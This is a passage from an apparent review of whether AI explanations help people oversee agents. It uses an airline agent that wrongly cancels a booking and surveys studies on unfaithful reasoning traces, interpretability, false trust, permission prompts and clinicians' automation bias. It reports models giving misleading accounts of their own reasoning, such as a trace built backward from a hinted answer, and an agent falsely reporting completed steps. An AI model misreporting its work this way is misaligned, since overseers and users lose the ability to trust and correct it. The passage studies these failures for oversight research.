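- *Completeness*: the trace should include every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning should be correct by the relevant standards.

Barez and colleagues say that the last condition is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then describe all four conditions as necessary. It would be better to drop the last one for an investigation, since the airline's trace is useful because it records the agent's mistake.

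Some flaws in a model's written reasoning would mislead a reader more than others. In one example, a model writes that a triangle's longest side is 16 when it is 13, then uses 13 later without correcting itself. A careful reader would notice that mistake, but would have no such warning when a model goes on writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research by Boppana and colleagues showing that this can happen. It also reports evidence that reasoning traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer.

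Many researchers still rely on traces. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces, and 21.7% of them made claims that would fail if the traces were unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts every omission as a false account. A short text cannot include everything that influenced an answer, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete but otherwise accurate. In three small models, the test marked at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, which means the traces had been contributing to the answer even though they did not mention the hint.

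The models also answered each question many times. One model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that it often left the hint out by chance. When the hint was hidden in data tags or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

The 90% figure could arise even if most traces omitted the hint. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. A researcher can generate 16 traces, but the airline's record contains the one that preceded the cancellation, and that trace may omit the cause. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the rest of a trace false, but an incomplete trace can do as much harm as a false one to someone who needs the missing cause.

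### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from a test that doesn't involve hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short profiles and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different profile, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

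gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Results were similar when the predictors read reasoning traces instead.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about a model that an outsider would not guess from its answer.

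But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Mayne and colleagues used models as predictors, so their experiment does not show that passengers or engineers would benefit from the explanations. The tasks were also single yes-or-no judgements, not runs of many steps. Within those limits, the finding is compatible with the hint tests, because self-explanations can be informative on average even if a substantial minority mislead. The airline could reasonably use its agent's explanations to decide where to look first, but should not settle a claim on the basis of one.

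Investigators can often find what caused a model's behaviour without relying on the model's own account. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated investigator that edits a prompt, reruns it and counts how often the behaviour recurs. Google's Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the names had caused the error. A full investigation costs one or two dollars and requires only the ability to run the model, so an airline could test its fare policy the same way. The test would show which wording caused the error, but not what happened inside the model.

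### Looking inside the model

To find out what happened inside, specialists examine a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text.

| Method | What the specialist does | What it could check in the airline case |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to detect one piece of information in the activations | Whether the model represented the ticket as basic economy when it formed s1 |
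| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a second network to split the activations into features, each with a short description | Whether features about fare restrictions were active when the model read the ticket data |
| Neuron-level analysis | Looks for single units that respond to an input or affect an output | Whether some units respond to "economy" whatever word comes before it |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run into another | Whether activations from a correct reading would prevent the cancellation |

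A probe or a sparse autoencoder can show that information is present in the model, but not that the model used it. Patching tests whether the model used it by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes too. This follows the same logic as correcting the false entry in s1 and rerunning the agent, but the change is made inside the network.

What researchers find inside a model can contradict what the model writes about itself. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined an ordinary calculation with something like a remembered table of rough sums. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The trace looked like a derivation, and a reader would have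 had to check the arithmetic to suspect otherwise, but the internal analysis showed that the model had started from 4 and chosen an intermediate value that would lead to it.

Inspection can also provide evidence that a trace affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of one thing's effect passes through another. They found that some of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the trace even when the trace did not mention the hint.

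Results are less encouraging for behaviour that nobody planted in the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders and two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language help predict a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change how the model under study behaved. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, and the same was true when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

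The same kinds of tools had helped investigators in earlier tests to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues looked at why the tools failed here, and found that their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but hardly ever connected the two. One tool's output identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that actually changed the behaviour. In the airline case, such a tool might produce "fare restrictions" and "cancelling a booking", and the specialist would have to guess whether one had led to the other.

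The experiment did not cover probes, and it excluded patching because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment itself. Its results therefore count against using the tools it tested to identify the cause of everyday behaviour, but not against internal methods in general.

### Access, skill and long runs

All these methods need access to the activations. Anyone with enough computing power can get them from a model with public weights, but a company that rents a commercial model usually receives only text. The airline would need the developer to do the work or grant special access. Developers are cautious about granting such access. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic would generally try to share details of a model's architecture that are highly relevant to a risk assessment with outside evaluators, but warns of a high risk of leaks.

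The work also takes judgement, because a specialist has to choose which parts of the text to examine and what to compare them with, and has to know that an active feature is not necessarily a cause. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, the sparse autoencoder returned descriptions of the 15 most active features at up to 32 points in the text, for a maximum of 480 descriptions per query. At 15 per token, a run of 20,000 tokens would produce 300,000 descriptions. The specialist therefore has to use the execution record to get some idea of where the error occurred before starting.

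This is one reason why inspection suits single steps better than whole runs. Another is that much of a run happens outside the model. Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent's failures can arise from feedback between its parts, so explaining each part separately does not explain the whole. Activations might show how the agent came to misread the fare rule in s1, but not that the cancellation tool lacked an automatic check or that someone else bought the last Friday seat before a4.

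Even a successful inspection would produce a finding like "patching these activations at the ticket lookup reduced cancellations from 28 in 30 runs to 3". An engineer at the developer could use that to look for the same fault elsewhere. The passenger would need someone to explain that it meant the agent had confused two kinds of ticket, and would have to trust that explanation.

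## What explanations do for users without expertise

An explanation can make a person without expertise feel informed, help them predict what an agent will do next, help them accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, or let them do something about an error. Researchers have mostly measured how people feel and what they accept, but a passenger who has lost a booking mainly needs to do something about it.

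### Feeling informed and being in control

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 131 people recruited online planned a parent's afternoon. Each of 19 goals was worth a number of points, and no plan could meet them all. Participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination, and planning software could tell them which goals conflicted. One group asked about conflicts in a chat run by a language model, while the other chose from a fixed list of questions and got template answers.

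The chat users rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but their plans averaged 20.8 points out of 27, against 20.5 for the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chat users who asked more questions scored higher, but this may be because keen participants both ask more and plan better. Every participant had some kind of explanation, so the experiment does not show how people would have done without any.

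Many lay users in a pilot study struggled to think of questions. The software suggested some in the main experiment, and these made up 62% of the questions chat users asked. An airline could likewise offer buttons such as "Why did you cancel instead of changing my ticket?" and "Why didn't you ask me first?"

People can also gain control without any explanation. In *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), 22 pairs of non-experts played a game in which an AI balanced a pole on a moving cart. One player could push the cart around with two circles on the screen, and the other could see where the cart had to go. Nobody explained how the cart or the circles worked, yet 14 pairs were playing well within half an hour. Most of the players who steered learned how the cart would respond, which is a practical form of prediction. They could learn this because they saw the effect of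 each move at once and could lose as often as they liked, whereas the airline passenger had only one booking to lose.

### An experiment on false trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who must decide whether to believe an AI's answer that they cannot check. The participants were high-school graduates, who each received eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

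The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right (a one-sided explanation), or arguments both for and against it (a two-sided explanation). Other models wrote the summaries and the arguments. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

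false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted)

| What participants saw | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
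| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups are consistent with 24 participants in each group, not 25. The figures for correct judgements come from the paper's statistical appendix and agree with the acceptance rates, but some of the figures in the main text differ slightly.

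In Palod and colleagues' data, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. This contradicts their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that the answer-only participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The acceptance rates also contradict the claim that traces persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. People who saw a trace accepted a larger share of the right answers than people who saw only the answer (75.0% against 60.4%), and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people told right from wrong, was 6 percentage points with the answer only, 15 with a summary, 16 with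 a one-sided explanation, and 21 with either a trace or a two-sided explanation. Two-sided explanations therefore helped people about as much as traces did, but they did so by somewhat raising acceptance of right answers and reducing acceptance of wrong ones.

The statistical evidence for any of these differences is weak. Palod and colleagues did not test false trust, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (38% to 57% for the answer only, 32% to 50% for two-sided explanations). On other outcomes, they tested each group against the two-sided one. People who saw two-sided explanations judged answers correctly more often than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). But the paper reports 15 such comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many.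 In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the difference in correct judgments is 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

Palod and colleagues also divided the results by how familiar participants were with each problem. When participants thought they could solve a problem given time, two-sided explanations had the lowest false trust, at 36% compared with 51% for the answer only. When they could not solve it at all, which is closer to the passenger's position, false trust was 44% with traces, 46% with two-sided explanations and 54% with the answer only. These subgroups are small, so two-sided explanations are promising but unproven.

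The results on feeling informed are clearer. Palod and colleagues asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. The one-sided explanations scored highest even though they came from a different model, which had no information about how R1 had reached the answer. That model was given the answer and instructed to argue that it was correct. A company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction would probably choose the one-sided ones.

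People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. They judged the answer first and may have rated the trace more kindly if they already agreed with the answer, so this difference does not show that helpful-looking traces persuaded them.

### When the system is usually right

Few companies would deploy a system that is wrong half the time. Palod and colleagues chose this rate on purpose, since false trust is rare when nearly every answer is right. Their acceptance rates can be used to estimate what would happen with a better system. If q is the share of answers that are right, r the share of right answers that people accept, and w the share of wrong answers that they accept, then:

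false trust = (1 − q)w / [qr + (1 − q)w]

For the answer-only group at q = 0.95, this is (0.05 × 0.542) / (0.95 × 0.604 + 0.05 × 0.542), or 4.5%.

| What people see | False trust if 95% of answers are right | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.5% | 60% |
| Reasoning trace | 3.7% | 74% |
| Summary of the trace | 3.9% | 65% |
| One-sided explanation | 4.0% | 72% |
| Two-sided explanation | 3.5% | 67% |
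| Anything, if they accept every answer | 5.0% | 95% |

False trust is now about 4% in every group, but people are no better at spotting errors than before and still accept about half of the wrong answers. If an airline's system gave a million answers, 50,000 would be wrong, and customers would believe 23,000 to 29,000 of them, depending on the type of explanation. A company could truthfully report low false trust even though its explanations did little to help customers catch mistakes.

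With such a system, people would make far more correct judgements by accepting every answer, because cautious people reject so many right ones. Compared with a trace, a two-sided explanation would prevent people from accepting about 4 wrong answers in every 1,000, but would also lead them to reject about 69 more right ones. It would be worth using only if believing a wrong answer did roughly 19 times as much harm as doubting a right one. That could easily be true before an airline cancels a booking, when doubt means waiting a few minutes for a member of staff, but it is unlikely to be true of a question about baggage allowances.

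These estimates assume that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. If they learned that the system was nearly always right, they would probably accept more of both.

### Checking an agent's work

Checking an agent's work means reviewing many steps instead of one answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants had experience with agents, so members of the public would probably be no better at checking an agent's work.

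In the first study, people used a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none got the right figure. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the basket contained only two.

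For the second study, the researchers designed three ways to summarise a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong results as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The airline agent's steps would look reasonable too, and a flowchart of them would not show that it had applied the wrong fare rule.

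The third study compared an improved version of the checklist with the agent's original display. With the checklist, participants found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their accuracy rose only slightly, from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Their average confidence in those mistakes was higher with the checklist, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

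One likely reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. An airline that displayed "fare rules checked" with a tick would give the passenger the same false reassurance. The tick would be more reliable if separate software had compared the ticket with the policy.

Noticing a problem is also different from being able to correct it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers, in which the method affected how often people came across problem actions more than how well they could correct them.

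### Approving without reading

If an agent asks for approval before acting, the user can stop the action before it does any harm, but many agents do not ask. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents at the time typically worked from start to finish on their own, and users checked only the result.

When agents ask for permission, people often approve without reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handle files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the user was approving. The first sample is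 tiny and the second consists of reported problems, so neither can show how often the public approves actions without reading the prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that even professionals who review code written by agents tend to approve more and check less over time.

People who encounter errors in AI answers do not always become more careful. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them users of language models, about made-up facts in the models' answers. Of the users, 49% said that such errors had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some relied on a model for everyday questions but not for important ones. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it.

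A company should not treat a long series of approvals as evidence that users trust its agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to keep working. Product design is partly responsible. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between answering many prompts and letting another language model decide, and users may have little or no control over that model.

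Careful reading would not always help either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. The airline's passenger might see the name of the cancellation tool and a booking number.

### Showing the consequences

Better prompts can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file it has built from the raw invoices. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

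| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for this effect runs from about 20 points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests whether they saw the log or the stated consequence. The airline agent's error began three steps before the cancellation, so a single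 sentence about the consequence might not reveal it.

The balance also changes when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 requests is forbidden and people behave as they did in the experiment. Among 10,000 requests, replacing the short description with the fullest prompt would stop about 31 more forbidden actions but also block about 580 more legitimate ones. Each decision would take about twice as long. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare, so real users might stop reading the better prompts too. These drawbacks are a good reason to use such prompts only for actions that could do serious or permanent damage.

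### From answers to actions

The results on exam questions may not carry over to agents. A wrong answer to a physics problem does harm only if someone believes it, whereas the airline's cancellation took effect regardless of what the passenger believed. An explanation could have saved the seat only if it came before the cancellation, though a later one can still help the passenger decide whether to use the agent again.

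Palod and colleagues also chose people who could not check the answers. The passenger could not check the fare rule either, but knew better than anyone that they had agreed to take a Friday flight and had not agreed to give up the Thursday one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result often depended on personal preferences and changed during the task. Lay users are therefore well placed to check whether an agent has understood what they want, even if they struggle to check whether it has followed the rules.

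*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details. When an airline's agent asks customers to approve a plan, it should therefore explain how the plan would affect them, and not expect them to find technical mistakes. The airline remains responsible for checking the details, even after a customer approves the plan.

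### What a lay user can usefully be told

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 users, policymakers and people who build AI systems. Only 28% of the users said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders.

In *Explainability as a means for transparency?*, Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt held focus groups with 26 people about three fictitious AI apps. Participants wanted background information as well as explanations of how the apps worked, and what they asked for depended heavily on how serious an error would be. Because the apps were fictitious, the results don't show whether the information participants thought they wanted would help them.

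The best time to tell the passenger something was just before the cancellation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the agent's plan and asking for confirmation before a step that cannot be reversed. A useful preview might read:

"To move you to Friday, I would cancel your Thursday booking first. I have not reserved a Friday seat, and only one is left. If someone else buys it, you will have no booking. I am assuming your ticket cannot be changed directly. You can keep Thursday, or ask staff to check."

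The passenger can see the danger in this without knowing the fare rules. The message also states the agent's assumption, which participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues particularly valued, and offers an option besides yes or no. It puts the cancellation and the new booking into a single decision, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends for related actions. Facts about seats and bookings should come from the airline's booking system, since a preview written by the agent alone could repeat the agent's mistakes.

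A case against the proposed action could also help, but only if it contains real evidence. Palod and colleagues reproduce a two-sided explanation of a correct answer to a calculus problem, in which the arguments against the answer are mostly mistakes that someone might have made. A similar warning that "fare rules can be misread" would apply to every ticket, so it wouldn't help the passenger judge this one. The statement "Your ticket is standard economy, and the policy lets staff change those" would have exposed the error.

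Sources can help for similar reasons. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. But Ryser and colleagues cite research showing that people trust answers with invented references until they check the references. A link should therefore lead to the exact fare rule, worded so that a customer can compare it with their ticket.

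People also need to know what an agent cannot do reliably. Some of the builders interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) thought that knowing these limits mattered more to non-technical users than knowing how the system works internally. That is an opinion rather than a test result, but it is easy to act on. The airline could state at the start of the chat that its agent sometimes misapplies fare rules and that staff can review any cancellation.

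After an error, a way to reverse it helps the passenger more than an explanation of its cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants wanted to return to a faulty step, correct it and let the agent continue from there. If the airline held cancelled seats for an hour, the passenger could get the Thursday seat back without knowing anything about s1.

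If nobody can reverse the action, the passenger needs to know how to appeal. A short notice could give the ticket type, the reason the agent recorded for cancelling, a reference number for the execution record, and the name of a team that can rebook or refund. The passenger may not see that "standard economy" and "cannot be changed" contradict each other, but someone who knows the fare rules would see it at once.

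## Whether professionals can act on explanations

An airline employee who knows the fare rules might understand such a notice and still be unable to help. To act on an explanation, a professional needs competence in the subject, an understanding of the system, access to the record, the authority to stop or correct the agent, and time. In the airline case, a supervisor would have to know which tickets staff can change and that the agent sometimes misapplies rules. The supervisor would also need to see the ticket data, have permission to block the cancellation, and receive the request early enough to check it before a3. If any one of these were missing, the seat could be lost.

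### Four professionals

The table gives a typical position for four kinds of professional, although individual jobs vary widely.

| Condition | Clinician | Software engineer | Compliance officer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence in the subject | Strong | Strong, weaker for code they did not write | Strong on the rules | Strong on testing, often weaker on the client's business |
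| Understanding of the system | Usually little | Partial | Usually little | Strong |
| Access to the record | The output and the patient's notes | Often good | Whatever colleagues and suppliers hand over | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Authority | Can ignore the advice | Can stop the agent or reject its work | Can sometimes suspend a system | Can report, but rarely stop anything |
| Time | Minutes per patient | Too little to read everything | Mostly after the event | Days or weeks, after the event |

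A compliance officer, who checks that an organisation follows the rules, relies heavily on information from other people. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the knowledge gaps between the company that develops a model, the one that builds it into a system and the one that uses it. An airline's compliance officer might know consumer law thoroughly and still have no way to learn how the model handles conflicting rules. Zhu and colleagues warn that hidden reasoning undermines audits in regulated industries for the same reason.

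METR's investigators at OpenAI understood agents well and had a huge record, but they were short of time and could not use the model that ran most of the agents. A regulator may have more power to intervene, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise needed to oversee agents.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns clinicians and developers.

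### Clinicians and a biased model

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The US Food and Drug Administration had called for explainable models so that clinicians could review the models' reasoning. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

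Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

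Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The heatmaps' apparent benefit against biased models was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), and even a benefit at the top of that range would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

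Some of the heatmaps did contain a warning, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia. Jabbour argues that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. These clinicians knew a great deal about lungs, but a heatmap shows which part of an image a model used, not what it inferred from that part.

The experiment used written cases and image models that are now old. However, the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment in which heatmaps also added little for specialists. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant.

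### Experts and their expectations

Experts may also judge explanations by the wrong standard. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to recommend or reject image-recognition models based on their explanations. Each explanation highlighted part of an image and came with a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The researchers invented the highlights and the scores so they could pair a very high or very low score with a highlight on the right or wrong part of the image.

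One task was to tell two lung conditions apart on X-rays, which made the doctors the experts. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, and the students were the experts because the researchers taught only them the difference. In both tasks, laypeople's trust tended to follow the faithfulness score, while experts' trust followed how well the highlight matched what they already knew.

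All the results for experts were statistically significant, but some for laypeople were not. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests and say they divided 0.05 by 36 to get their significance threshold. That gives about 0.0014, but they report a threshold of 0.0001, so they may have dismissed some results that their method would have accepted.

The laypeople saw a score that told them how faithful the explanation was, which real products rarely provide, so the finding does not mean that they can detect a faithful explanation. The experts' approach is also partly sensible, because an expert is right to reject a model when a faithful explanation shows that it is relying on the background. The danger comes from an unfaithful explanation that agrees with the expert's knowledge. A brief lesson about butterflies produced the same pattern as a medical degree, so the pattern does not take years of training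 to develop.

The airline's agent could mislead an expert in a similar way. A fares manager knows that staff cannot change basic economy tickets. If the agent wrote "fare cannot be changed, so cancel and rebook," the reason would sound familiar, and the manager might approve the cancellation without checking whether this ticket was basic economy.

### Doctors working with language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which should be easier for a doctor to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Some radiologists worked alone, and others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

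| Advice from the model | The model's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
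| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often, but the model was also right more often when it gave its reasoning. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from the model giving better advice, rather than from doctors checking that advice better. The figures are weak support for the researchers' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

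The quality of the reasoning also seems to have mattered little. When the diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94% of the time if it was flawed.

The lists of five diagnoses led to the most over-reliance, although doctors routinely consider several. In 7 of the 20 cases, the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, and in 3 of those 7 the correct one was lower on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of other diagnoses. The lists contained no arguments against the model's top answer, unlike the two-sided explanations that students saw in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

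*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

Experts can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, the model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists. Teaching professionals only to be suspicious would therefore lead them to reject even more good advice.

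### Automation bias and experience

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a clear test of whether experience prevents it. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

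| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions and presented them as AI advice, so the study measured how people respond to such advice, not how a real product performs.

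*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics where some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. Researchers who tried to identify these doctors from their notes did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but the test could have missed a few cases in which they accepted a serious error.

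The effort of checking may explain some of the difference between studies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with a task when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. It also cites a review by Fok and Weld, who concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify an answer.

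Expertise should therefore help most when it makes checking quick. A fares specialist who sees the ticket type beside the relevant rule can spot the airline agent's error in seconds, but would have much less of an advantage with a 40-step log.

### Developers who supervise agents

Software developers come closest to meeting all five conditions. They know the subject, can often see what an agent did, and can stop it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not a significant difference.

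Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of no such problem. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for most kinds of action. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show what caused these differences.

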